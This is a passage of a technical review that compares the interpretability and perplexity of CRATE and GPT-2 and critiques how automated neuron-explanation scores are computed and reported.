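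The slow convergence could also come from either the architecture or a training recipe that doesn't suit it. Other results give some reason to think that engineering matters. Bai and Ma cite 2024 work by Yang and colleagues on CRATE-α, a scaled-up version of CRATE for images with a modified sparse coding block, which performed comparably to a standard vision transformer. They also cite Yu and colleagues for the claim that CRATE performs comparably on language after fine-tuning, which means further training on a particular task. Ma is an author of both papers, and neither compares next-token loss with that of a GPT-2 twin. Still, the results suggest that the gap in the table could be smaller for other white-box designs.

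### The skip connection and the shared dictionary

CRATE has no skip connection around the ISTA block, so the block has to rebuild everything that later layers will need. Two steps of ISTA generally can't do this exactly. In the small example with three dictionary columns, the rebuilt vector was much shorter than the input and pointed about 16 degrees away from it. The next layer's normalisation can correct the length but not the direction. A trained dictionary may do much better than this made-up one, and a layer is often meant to change the vector. Still, unwanted errors could build up over 12 layers.

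The effect could apply even to the simplest predictions, where the current token alone makes the next one easy to guess, such as "York" after "New". GPT-2-1L can make such a guess through its skip connections without using any MLP neurons. CRATE-1L has to send the same information through its 512 neurons, which leaves less capacity for other information.

To measure this effect, someone could add an ordinary skip connection around the ISTA block, so that the output is h + Dz₂, and retrain the model. If the loss fell to GPT-2's level, the missing skip connection would be the main cause of CRATE's higher loss. But adding it would remove part of CRATE's appeal for interpretability, since the code would no longer describe everything the block passes on.

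The shared dictionary may also raise the loss. A GPT-2 neuron can respond to "Eiffel" and make "Paris" more likely, but a CRATE neuron only adds the "Eiffel" direction back. CRATE has to make the link to Paris another way, such as through the output matrix of its attention block or a combination of several neurons. The shared matrix in CRATE's attention could have a similar effect on the loss.

Sharing matrices also halves the number of MLP weights. If GPT-2's loss rose when the second matrix of each MLP was forced to be the transpose of the first, the cause could therefore be either the restriction or the lost weights. Doubling the number of neurons in each MLP from 3,072 to 6,144 would restore the original number of weights while keeping the restriction. If the wider model still had a higher loss than ordinary GPT-2, the restriction itself would be a cause, whereas if it matched GPT-2,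 the lost weights would explain the rise.

### What sparsity costs

Bai and Ma attribute the higher perplexity to the ISTA operator making the model's representations sparse, which they say makes prediction harder. They cite a similar observation by Bricken and colleagues that pushing a model towards monosemantic neurons can hurt its performance.

Bai and Ma found that CRATE's codes are denser than GPT-2's hidden activations in the 6- and 12-layer models. This is a problem for the simplest version of this explanation, because if sparse neurons alone made a model worse, GPT-2 should perform worse than CRATE.

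They respond that the two measurements cover different things. GPT-2's hidden layer is sparse, but the model adds its output to a dense residual stream, whereas CRATE's code is the block's whole representation of the token. This is a reasonable point, and it would mean that sparsity hurts CRATE mainly because there is no dense path around the code. The harm would then depend on the missing skip connection as much as on the sparsity.

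Bai and Ma also tracked the density of the codes during training. After 1.6 billion tokens, the share of active neurons in CRATE fell steadily from layer to layer, as it was designed to. This pattern faded as training continued, and GPT-2 never showed it. They suggest that CRATE "overfits" on next-token prediction because it trains on so many tokens. That can't be overfitting in the usual sense, where a model gets worse on text it hasn't seen, because they report that the validation loss also converges well. More likely, training optimizes only for low loss, so the layerwise pattern gradually fades when losing it improves prediction.

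In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on how much sparsity hurts performance, because they changed little else. They wanted to make models faster, not more interpretable. They trained transformers with 1.5 billion parameters on about 30 billion tokens and added a penalty on the absolute values of the hidden activations to the training loss. The models kept their normal skip connections and separate matrices. Each layer had 5,632 hidden neurons in a gated MLP, a newer design that multiplies two sets of activations together.

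| Activation function and training | Average active neurons per token | Loss | Perplexity relative to ReLU without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, no penalty | 5,632 | 2.240 | 1.5% lower |
| ReLU, no penalty | 911 | 2.255 | – |
| ReLU, penalty | 29 | 2.297 | 4.3% higher |
| ReLU, penalty, revived neurons | 29 | 2.298 | 4.4% higher |
| ReLU, penalty introduced gradually | 108 | 2.293 | 3.9% higher |

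SiLU is a smooth function that almost never outputs an exact zero, so all 5,632 neurons count as active. Switching from SiLU to the ReLU model with the standard penalty reduces that number to 29 and raises perplexity by about 6%. The penalty accounts for most of this increase, at 4.3%. Cetin and colleagues call the increase in loss negligible because the loss stays within 2% of the baseline. That figure is correct for loss, but the same difference is a larger percentage of perplexity.

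The increase is still far smaller than the 26% to 42% between CRATE and GPT-2 in the small models, even though only about 0.5% of the neurons are active on any token, on average. The penalty barely changed average accuracy on seven reasoning tests, which fell from 46.4% to 46.2%. In models with the older MLP design that GPT-2 uses, accuracy fell from 46.6% to 46.5%.

Too much sparsity makes a model less accurate. When Cetin and colleagues made the sparsity penalty 1.5 times as strong, the gated model's accuracy fell to 44.8%. They report essentially no drop in task performance up to this level in their main text, but the figures in their appendix show one.

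With the standard penalty, more than 30% of the neurons were also dead, meaning they stayed inactive for whole training steps of about a million tokens each. Cetin and colleagues almost eliminated dead neurons by repeatedly adding noise to their weights, but the loss didn't change, so dead neurons probably weren't the reason for the higher perplexity.

The sparse models may perform so well partly because they can use more neurons where more are useful. Even under the strongest penalty, where the average token activated less than one neuron per layer, a small fraction of tokens activated several hundred. In the model with the standard penalty, activity was highest at the start of a text, where there is little context, and lowest on tokens such as "doesn", whose continuation is easy to guess.

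These results don't transfer directly to CRATE. The smallest model that Cetin and colleagues trained has 0.5 billion parameters, about six times as many as CRATE-12L, and they found that larger models use fewer active neurons. The average fell from 39 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 24 in one with 2 billion parameters. A layer with only 512 neurons can have fewer of them inactive before performance suffers, so sparsity could reduce the small CRATE models' performance by more than 4%. But CRATE's codes are much less sparse than the activations in Cetin's models, at least at the start of training, when about half the entries are active. Sparse activations alone therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the gap.

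An easy way to test this would be to retrain CRATE with λ set to zero. The ISTA block would keep its ReLU, shared dictionary and position in the residual stream, and only the explicit sparsity penalty would be removed. If the loss stayed about the same, the penalty wouldn't be what makes CRATE worse at prediction, and the missing bypass and shared matrices would be more likely causes.

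## Scoring a neuron with an explainer and a simulator

CRATE's higher perplexity is only worth accepting if its neurons are easier to interpret. CRATE-12L has 36,864 neurons (12 layers of 3,072), too many to check by hand, since a person would have to study many pieces of text for each one. Bai and Ma therefore use language models to explain the neurons and score the explanations, following a method from OpenAI. The method is fast, but an explanation can score well even if it is wrong about many texts.

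### Explain, simulate, correlate

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied the method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They used GPT-4 both to write the explanations and to score them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a large amount of text through the model, record the neuron's activation on every token, and pick out a few excerpts, usually the ones with the highest activations.
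2. Give these excerpts and their activations to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description such as "colour words".
3. Give the description to another language model, the simulator, together with excerpts that don't show the activations. The simulator predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

For each token, the simulator in OpenAI's code assigns a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10. The prediction is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If the simulator gives 0 a probability of 70%, 5 a probability of 20% and 10 a probability of 10%, the prediction is 2. The simulator therefore has to be a model whose output probabilities are accessible.

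OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found an average score of 0.16 in a sample of 400 of these neurons. The score also depends on the explainer. OpenAI found that more capable explainers raised the average, and that GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than humans did. A low score can therefore mean that the neuron is hard to describe or that the explainer described it badly. OpenAI also raised scores by training models with different activation functions, so there was already some evidence that a model's design affects the score.

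### The correlation by hand

If a is the true activation of a token and s the simulated one, with averages ā and s̄ over all the scored tokens, the correlation is

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) ÷ √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

It equals 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the true values, and it is close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Suppose the explanation is "colour words" and the text has six tokens:

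| | a | pale | blue | and | green | flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Both rows have an average of 2.33. The products of the deviations add up to 55.3, and the squared deviations add up to 67.3 for the true values and 51.3 for the simulated ones. The correlation is 55.3 ÷ √(67.3 × 51.3), or about 0.94. The simulator wrongly predicted some activity on "pale" and underestimated "green", but its values mostly matched the true pattern.

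Now suppose that the neuron is polysemantic and also fires on nationalities, which the explanation doesn't mention:

| | a | Korean | blue | and | green | flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The averages are 3.5 and 2, and the same calculation gives 46 ÷ √(75.5 × 56), or about 0.71. The score falls, but perhaps by less than you would expect for an explanation that misses a third of the neuron's total activation. In a real test, most tokens have an activation of zero. Adding 634 tokens with true and simulated values of zero would raise the score to 0.81.

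Doubling every simulated value would leave the correlation unchanged, so the simulator only has to get the relative sizes right. Bai and Ma average the correlation over neurons and report it in hundredths, so a score of 6.8 means an average correlation of 0.068. The average doesn't show how the correlations are spread across neurons. If a tenth of the neurons had a correlation of 0.7 and the rest had 0, the reported score would be 7, the same as if every neuron had a correlation of 0.07.

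### The three versions used for CRATE

Bai and Ma calculate the score in three ways. The top-and-random and random-only versions come from OpenAI. The Anthropic-style version follows Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. They didn't release their code, so Bai and Ma rebuilt the method from OpenAI's code. For each layer, Bai and Ma run 8,000 excerpts of 1,024 tokens from the Pile's test set through the model, or about 8.2 million tokens. The explainer and the simulator then work with much shorter excerpts.

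| | Top-and-random | Random-only | Anthropic-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per excerpt | 64 | 64 | 8 |
| Excerpts for the explainer | 5 top | 5 top | 15 top, 5 random, 22 from across the activation range |
| Excerpts for the simulator | 5 top, 5 random | 5 random | 10 top, 5 random, 22 from across the activation range, 10 out-of-context snippets of 3 tokens |
| Tokens scored per neuron | 640 | 320 | 326 |

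"Top" excerpts are those on which the neuron fires most strongly. Bai and Ma choose the 22 excerpts from across the activation range by dividing it into 11 equal parts and taking two from each.

A neuron scores well on top-and-random if its strongest excerpts have something in common that the explainer can name and the simulator can recognise. The top excerpts ensure there is some activity to predict, but they make up half of the test and are extremely rare in ordinary text. The test uses the five strongest excerpts from 8.2 million tokens, which is enough text for 128,000 excerpts of 64 tokens. The score drops if an explanation misses a cause of strong firing, but the five random excerpts will rarely reveal that an explanation includes things the neuron ignores. Bai and Ma acknowledge that this version tends to accept overly broad explanations.

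Random-only scoring is closer to how a neuron behaves on ordinary text. A neuron that often fires on text unrelated to its explanation will score lower, so Bai and Ma treat this version as a test of specificity. Its weakness is the small sample. If a neuron fires on one token in 10,000, independently of the surrounding tokens, there is a 97% chance that it never fires in 320 tokens, which leaves the correlation undefined because the formula divides by zero. For a neuron that fires on one token in 100, that chance is 4%. Random-only scores therefore give little information about rarely active neurons, and how often neurons fire differs between CRATE and GPT-2.

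The Anthropic-style version also covers moderate and weak activations. A neuron that fires strongly on Korean text and weakly on many other things would look monosemantic from its top excerpts alone, because they would all be Korean. The short excerpts make it easier for the simulator to find the one token on which a sparse neuron fires, and Bai and Ma note that this biases the version towards sparse activations. Short excerpts also reveal less about whether the neuron stays inactive over a long passage. The out-of-context snippets can expose explanations that name a word when the neuron also depends on the surrounding context, but only if the model recomputes the activations on the snippet alone.

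Bai and Ma use Mistral-7B-instruct as the explainer and LLaMA-2-7B as the simulator, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each. The released code used GPT-4 as the explainer and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the simulator, but OpenAI stopped providing the output probabilities that a simulator needs. Bai and Ma consider LLaMA-2-70B an equally capable replacement but use the 7B model to save computation. They report that neither substitution affects their conclusions, although a stronger simulator changes individual scores.

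A small open model can do this task at least partly. Chen ran a somewhat newer one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons and got an average score of 0.125, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Detection accuracy

The main alternative replaces the token-by-token prediction with a yes-or-no question. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced it for SAE features, but it works equally well for neurons. A language model reads the explanation and a set of excerpts, and says for each excerpt whether it activates the neuron. Detection accuracy is the share of correct answers, usually averaged over the two kinds of excerpt:

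detection accuracy = ½ (share of activating excerpts judged "yes" + share of other excerpts judged "no")

If the model outputs "yes" for 9 out of 10 activating excerpts and "no" for 7 out of 10 others, its accuracy is 80%. Outputting "yes" every time gives 50%. The baseline is therefore 50% for detection accuracy and 0 for correlation, so the two scores can't be compared directly.

Detection takes little compute because the judge gives one answer per excerpt instead of one number per token. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts the saving at about 150-fold for Delphi, a system from the research group EleutherAI that combines detection with open models. However, detection ignores how strongly a neuron fires and on which token. "Texts about football" would be a poor explanation of a neuron that fires only on the word "goal", but a judge using it would still be right about most excerpts. Random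 non-activating excerpts are easy to reject, so they do little to expose an explanation that is too broad.

A variant called fuzzing returns to judging individual tokens. It marks some tokens in each excerpt, and a language model judges whether the marked ones fit the explanation.

### Explanations that claim too much

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested how accurate high-scoring explanations are. They picked 300 GPT-2 XL neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fitted the explanation.

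The neurons fired on only 64% of the examples that fitted their explanations (the precision), and the explanations covered 50% of the examples on which the neurons fired (the recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56 over the neurons, compared with 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons. The explanations therefore contain information, but they are often wrong. For example, a neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" and in a sentence about Philadelphia, but not on "Thursday".

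The score can miss such mistakes. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". In a top-and-random test, all five top excerpts contain "2000", and the explanation predicts them perfectly. The mistake affects the score only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance of that happening, so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score.

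The score still has some value despite these results. Huang's figures may understate how well the explanations describe strong firing, though not how well they describe the whole neuron. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as firing, whereas weak activations hardly affect a correlation. Bills and colleagues claimed only that an explanation with a score of 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest behaviour. Among the 300 neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. But all of these neurons had original scores between 0.8 and 1, so we can't infer from this whether a neuron at 0.8 has a better explanation than one at 0.1.

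The correlation formula has good support. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) applied two sanity checks to the common ways of scoring explanations and found that many scores didn't change after very large changes to the labels marking where a concept occurs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) cites that paper for identifying correlation as the most reliable choice. Correlation falls if the explanation misses activations or predicts ones that don't happen, and it doesn't require a threshold for what counts as firing.

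However, *Beyond Top Activations* computes the correlation over an entire dataset, while Bai and Ma use a few hundred tokens per neuron, often chosen because the neuron fires on them. The defence applies to the formula but not to this choice of text. Using a whole dataset is expensive, at least with human judges. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that labelling 50,000 images for one neuron and one explanation costs about $600 with three raters per image. At that rate, one layer of CRATE-12L would cost about $1.8 million.

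A remedy that takes fewer resources is to generate the test texts from the explanation, as Huang and colleagues did. *SAEExplainer* (2026) automates this with its input score. A language model writes texts that should activate the feature according to the explanation, along with neutral texts that shouldn't, and the test checks whether the feature responds to them in the original model. A neuron labelled "the years 2000 and 2001" would fail if it didn't respond to a text that mentioned 2001. This test would be particularly useful for comparing CRATE with GPT-2 if the explainer tends to write broader explanations for one model, since the top-and-random score would then favour that model.

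### When a neuron fires and what it does

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model uses the neuron the way its explanation suggests. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and the explanation "fires on full stops" fits both.

Huang and colleagues tested whether explanations identify neurons that matter by swapping activations between texts. For example, you could record a neuron's activation on "The year after 2000 is", then run the model on "The year after 2023 is" with the recorded value in place of the neuron's own. If this neuron is how the model represents the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

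Their experiments used tasks such as converting units, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capitals. The concepts behind these tasks covered about 80,000 of the neuron explanations, or 27%. For each concept, they ranked the neurons by how well the relevant explanation scored, swapped the activations of the top few per cent, then gradually included more. On every task except numbers, this changed the model's answers about as often as swapping randomly chosen neurons did.

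The swaps worked much better when Huang and colleagues instead chose neurons whose activations followed the concept closely in the test prompts. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons on this measure produced 80% of the total effect. This method had an advantage because it used activations from the test itself, but the result still shows that the explanation scores failed to find neurons that mattered. Huang and colleagues also never found a task on which swapping a single neuron reliably changed the answer, so they doubt that individual neurons are the right unit to explain.

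A related problem is that most explanations are based on a neuron's strongest activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which studies vision models, found that a neuron's influence on the output is spread fairly evenly over all inputs. Explaining a neuron from its top excerpts can therefore leave out most of its contribution.

Bai and Ma take a first step beyond firing patterns by manually activating some CRATE neurons, and they show examples in which the tokens that became more likely matched the explanation. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from a few examples how common such neurons are or whether CRATE has more of them than GPT-2. *SAEExplainer* describes an output score that could be used for such a comparison. The model writes text while a feature's activation is fixed at a high value, and then does the same with two randomly chosen features. A judge then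 uses the explanation to pick which of the three texts came from the original feature, and would be right a third of the time by guessing.

### Scores without training, or without an explanation

Interpretation scores may not measure what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia, a family of open language models in many sizes, randomised the weights in several ways, and trained SAEs on the activations. In many settings, the SAE features had similar scores to those from the trained models.

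One possible reason is that even a random network gives different words different activations. A feature could then respond only to the word "Tuesday", and "the word Tuesday" would correctly explain it. The score would be accurate, but it wouldn't show what the model learned from training. Heap and colleagues call such scores useful but insufficient, and recommend comparing them routinely with scores from random models and measuring how abstract the features are.

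Their result concerns SAE features and may not apply equally to neurons. An SAE is trained to find directions that are rarely active, whereas the model fixes each neuron's direction. But the same check would be easy to run on CRATE and GPT-2. If an untrained CRATE scored higher than an untrained GPT-2, part of the gap between the trained models could come from the architecture rather than from better-organised concepts.

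Chen looked for a different flaw, whether you can get a good score without reading the explanation. Top-and-random tests are vulnerable to this because they mix excerpts with strong activity and excerpts with almost none. Suppose a test has two excerpts of four tokens each, with true activations of (0, 8, 0, 6) and (0, 0, 0, 0). Predicting 1 for every token in the first excerpt and 0 for every token in the second gives a correlation of 0.57, even though the prediction doesn't identify which tokens in the first excerpt activate the neuron.

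In OpenAI's published data, each neuron's five top excerpts come first. Chen's rule predicts 1 for every token in these five excerpts and 0 everywhere else, and it scored 0.227 on average over the 400 neurons. GPT-4, with the explanations, scored 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the excerpts, so it couldn't have used this rule, and Chen came up with the rule after seeing the data. But the result shows that separating the active excerpts from the quiet ones can be enough to score higher than GPT-4 did with the explanations.

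Bai and Ma's top-and-random version uses the same mix of five top and five random excerpts, and their average scores on it are all below 0.10. Chen's 0.227 isn't a benchmark for these scores, because it comes from different neurons and a different text sample, but it is a reason to ask how much of a CRATE neuron's score comes from recognising the right topic and how much from picking out the right tokens. Recognising the topic is legitimate if the explanation names it, but the explanation is then less precise than the score might suggest. To separate the two, you can subtract each excerpt's average from its true and simulated activations before calculating the correlation. GPT-4 averaged 0.143 on this stricter measure, so its predictions contained some information about individual tokens.

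Chen also provides the best evidence that simulators use the explanations. He ran the same neurons through Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answer options instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.197 with the right explanations and 0.017 when he shuffled them so that each belonged to another neuron. On a new set of ordinary web text with SAE features, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Shuffling takes little work and would work for any model. For CRATE and GPT-2, the difference between the real and shuffled scores would be more informative than the real score alone.

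A more serious flaw in fuzzing is that the position of the marks can reveal the answer without the explanation. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of SAE features, usually cuts its activating excerpts so that the feature fires most strongly on the middle token. On 500 features of the smallest GPT-2, answering "yes" whenever the middle token had a mark gave an accuracy of 98%, compared with 84% for the language models that read the explanations. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, so these figures are less certain. Detection avoids this problem because it doesn't mark any tokens.

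### How much the score changes from run to run

A score should also stay about the same if someone repeats the measurement. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) checked this for SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They repeated the scoring with different text collections, random samples, explainers and wordings of the same explanation. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and 0 means that a feature's score in one run doesn't help predict its score in the next.

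| What changed between runs | Simulation, Pythia-160M | Simulation, Apertus-8B | Detection, Pythia-160M | Detection, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of text | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The last row supports the method. When the texts stay the same, rewording an explanation hardly changes which features score well, so the simulator responds to the meaning of an explanation more than to its exact words. But a new sample of text from the same collection completely reorders the features by simulation score. The ten best features in one sample overlap with the ten best in another about as much as two random selections would. A list of a model's "most interpretable neurons" from a single run is therefore close to random.

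Van der Ben and colleagues also found that these choices of procedure explain more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE does. In the simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random sample explains 59% of the variation and the type of SAE less than 7%. They conclude that results may differ between papers because the scoring procedures differ. That seems right, but the type of SAE may explain so little because the three types they compared are about equally interpretable, in which case even a perfect score would differ little between them.

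Bai and Ma avoid some of these problems by scoring both models with the same text collection, explainer and simulator. They also compare averages over whole layers, which vary much less than single-neuron scores. If single-neuron scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and their errors are independent, an average over 3,072 neurons has a standard error of about 0.004, or 0.4 in Bai and Ma's units. In the small models, with 512 neurons per layer, it would be about 0.9 in the same units.

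However, averaging doesn't remove errors that all the neurons share. Changing the text collection can shift every score in the same direction. In van der Ben and colleagues' tests on Pythia-160M, the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections. Such a shift would leave the difference between CRATE's and GPT-2's scores unchanged only if it affected both equally.

Van der Ben and colleagues want to keep automated scores. They argue that nothing else currently scales to millions of features, and that tests by intervention should complement the scores rather than replace them. They mainly recommend repeating the scoring on several random samples and reporting how much the results change. For Bai and Ma's comparison, this would show whether a small lead for CRATE persists on a new sample of text.

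## Reading the scores of CRATE and GPT-2

Bai and Ma average the interpretation scores over all the neurons in each layer and then over layers. This gives one number per model for each of the three versions of the score.

| Layers | Top-and-random: CRATE | GPT-2 | Random-only: CRATE | GPT-2 | Anthropic-style: CRATE | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 14.2 |
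| 2 | 8.05 | 4.2 | 6.95 | 1.95 | 11.35 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 3.57 | 8.43 | 1.37 | 11.23 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 7.96 | 5.4 | 6.36 | 3.14 | 10.4 | 8.52 |
| 12 | 6.8 | 6.34 | 5.12 | 2.67 | 8.88 | 8.65 |

A perfect simulation would score 100, and every average here is below 15. CRATE's neurons may be easier to explain than GPT-2's, but the typical neuron in either model is poorly explained.

With one layer, GPT-2 scores four to five points higher than CRATE on all three metrics. Adding a second layer reverses the result. CRATE's top-and-random score rises from 3.9 to 8.05, while GPT-2's falls from 8.8 to 4.2. Bai and Ma don't explain the reversal. CRATE's missing skip connection might contribute to its low one-layer score, though CRATE-2L also lacks it and scores well.

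CRATE's lead is largest at three layers and then shrinks on every metric. On top-and-random, it falls from 5.5 points at three layers to 2.6 at six and 0.5 at twelve, partly because CRATE's scores fall with depth and partly because GPT-2's score rises from 3.57 to 6.34. The models also differ in width and training length, so the change can't be attributed to depth alone. Still, nothing in the table suggests that the lead would grow in a bigger model.

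### Where the 103% comes from

In their abstract, Bai and Ma claim "up to 103% relative improvement" in interpretability, and their project page presents the result under the heading "Doubling Neuron-level Interpretability". They attribute the figure to the random-only metric at six layers, where CRATE's score of 6.36 is 2.03 times GPT-2's 3.14.

The study contains larger improvements than this one, despite the phrase "up to". The table below gives CRATE's lead in points, with the relative improvement in brackets.

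| Layers | Top-and-random | Random-only | Anthropic-style | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.9 (−56%) | −4.1 (−46%) | −4.1 (−29%) | −4.4 (−41%) |
| 2 | 3.9 (92%) | 5.0 (256%) | 1.2 (11%) | 3.3 (61%) |
| 3 | 5.5 (155%) | 7.1 (515%) | 2.0 (22%) | 4.9 (103%) |
| 6 | 2.6 (47%) | 3.2 (103%) | 1.9 (22%) | 2.6 (45%) |
| 12 | 0.5 (7%) | 2.5 (92%) | 0.2 (3%) | 1.0 (18%) |

By the same arithmetic, the improvement on random-only is 256% at two layers and 515% at three. Bai and Ma introduce the 103% in a sentence that also mentions "averaging the mean interpretability across all metrics", which doesn't fit a figure from one metric. Averaging the three metrics does give 103%, but at three layers instead of six, and that is the largest average improvement of the five sizes. The headline figure may originally have been this average. Either way, it doesn't describe the 12-layer model,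 where the improvement is 7% on top-and-random and 3% on the Anthropic-style score.

The percentage improvements are a poor guide because they divide by scores close to zero. The 515% comes mostly from GPT-2-3L's score of 1.37 and doesn't mean that CRATE-3L is exceptionally readable. If a slightly better explainer raised both models' scores by one point, the improvement would drop from 515% to about 300%, even though the gap between the models stayed the same. In the second layer of GPT-2-3L, the random-only score is −0.3 and CRATE's is 9.4, so their ratio of about −31 is meaningless.

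"Twice as interpretable" also depends on the choice of scale. Researchers often square a correlation to get the share of the variation in a neuron's activations that the simulation accounts for. At six layers, CRATE's correlation of 0.0636 accounts for 0.40% of the variation, and GPT-2's correlation of 0.0314 accounts for 0.10%. On this scale CRATE's score is four times GPT-2's instead of twice, and both models look much worse. The gap in points is more informative than either ratio, and at six layers it is 3.2 points out of a possible 100.

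### Scores by layer

A model's average score hides large differences between its layers. For the six-layer models, Bai and Ma publish the top-and-random score of every layer, both with their usual simulator, LLaMA-2-7B, and with the ten times larger LLaMA-2-70B.

| Layer | CRATE-6L, 7B simulator | GPT-2-6L, 7B simulator | CRATE-6L, 70B simulator | GPT-2-6L, 70B simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 13.7 | 10.1 | 14.5 |
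| 2 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 0.6 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Mean of layers 1–5 | 7.96 | 5.40 | 8.26 | 5.56 |
| Mean of layers 1–6 | 7.58 | 5.65 | 7.00 | 5.32 |

GPT-2's first layer has the highest score in either model, 13.7, compared with 10.5 for CRATE's first layer. First layers probably score well because their neurons depend heavily on the current token, and a single word is easy to name in an explanation. Most of CRATE's lead comes from two middle layers, the third and fourth, where it scores 5.8 and 8.0. GPT-2 scores 1.9 and 0.6 there, which means its simulated and true activations are almost unrelated.

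CRATE-12L follows a similar pattern in the top-and-random scores that Bai and Ma give for its first eleven layers. The first layer scores 13.6 and the second 8.2, the next eight range from 3.6 to 7.2, and the eleventh scores 9.4. The first layer raises the average noticeably, since the other ten average 6.1. GPT-2-12L's scores by layer appear only in a chart, so an exact layer-by-layer comparison isn't possible at the largest size.

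With the usual simulator, every layer of the small models CRATE-2L and CRATE-3L scores higher than the same layer of its GPT-2 counterpart, on both top-and-random and random-only scoring.

### The last layer

Bai and Ma write that they discard the last layer of both models in all evaluations because, according to earlier work on CRATE image models, CRATE's last layer is biased towards the pretraining task. The idea is reasonable, because the last layer prepares the next-token prediction, and its neurons may do less to describe the input.

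They don't apply the rule consistently, though. The published averages at six layers match the mean of the first five, and the 12-layer average for CRATE matches the mean of its first eleven. But the averages for the two- and three-layer models include every layer. (At one layer there would be nothing left to score without the last one.)

The layer omitted from the averages for CRATE-6L and GPT-2-6L is one where GPT-2 scores higher, 6.9 to 5.7. Including it lowers CRATE's average on this metric from 7.96 to about 7.6 and raises GPT-2's from 5.40 to about 5.7. CRATE's published lead shrinks by about a quarter, from 2.6 points (47%) to 1.9 (34%). Bai and Ma don't give the sixth layer's scores on the other two metrics.

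Dropping the last layer of the small models instead would hardly change CRATE's lead on the top-and-random score. It would be 3.5 points rather than 3.9 at two layers, and 5.4 rather than 5.5 at three.

At 12 layers, the last layer's effect is unknown because neither model has a published score for it. GPT-2's twelfth layer would need to beat CRATE's by 5.1 points to erase CRATE's lead on the top-and-random score, and by 2.5 points to erase its lead on the Anthropic-style score. In the six-layer models, GPT-2's last layer beat CRATE's on top-and-random by 1.2 points with the small simulator and 3.4 with the large one. A reversal at 12 layers therefore looks unlikely on top-and-random but is quite possible on the Anthropic-style score.

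### Is CRATE steadier across layers?

Bai and Ma also claim that CRATE's interpretability is "much more steady than GPT-2 across all model sizes", which they measure by the variance of the layer scores. The table below shows the square root of each variance, the standard deviation, because it is in the same units as the scores.

| Layers | Top-and-random: CRATE | GPT-2 | Random-only: CRATE | GPT-2 | Anthropic-style: CRATE | GPT-2 |
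|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

CRATE's scores vary less across layers than GPT-2's on all three metrics in the three-, six- and twelve-layer models. In the two-layer models, CRATE has the higher variance on two of the metrics, top-and-random (0.06 against 0.01) and random-only (1.1 against 0.12). These exceptions aren't very important, because the standard deviation over two layers is just half the difference between two scores. One-layer models have no variation across layers to compare.

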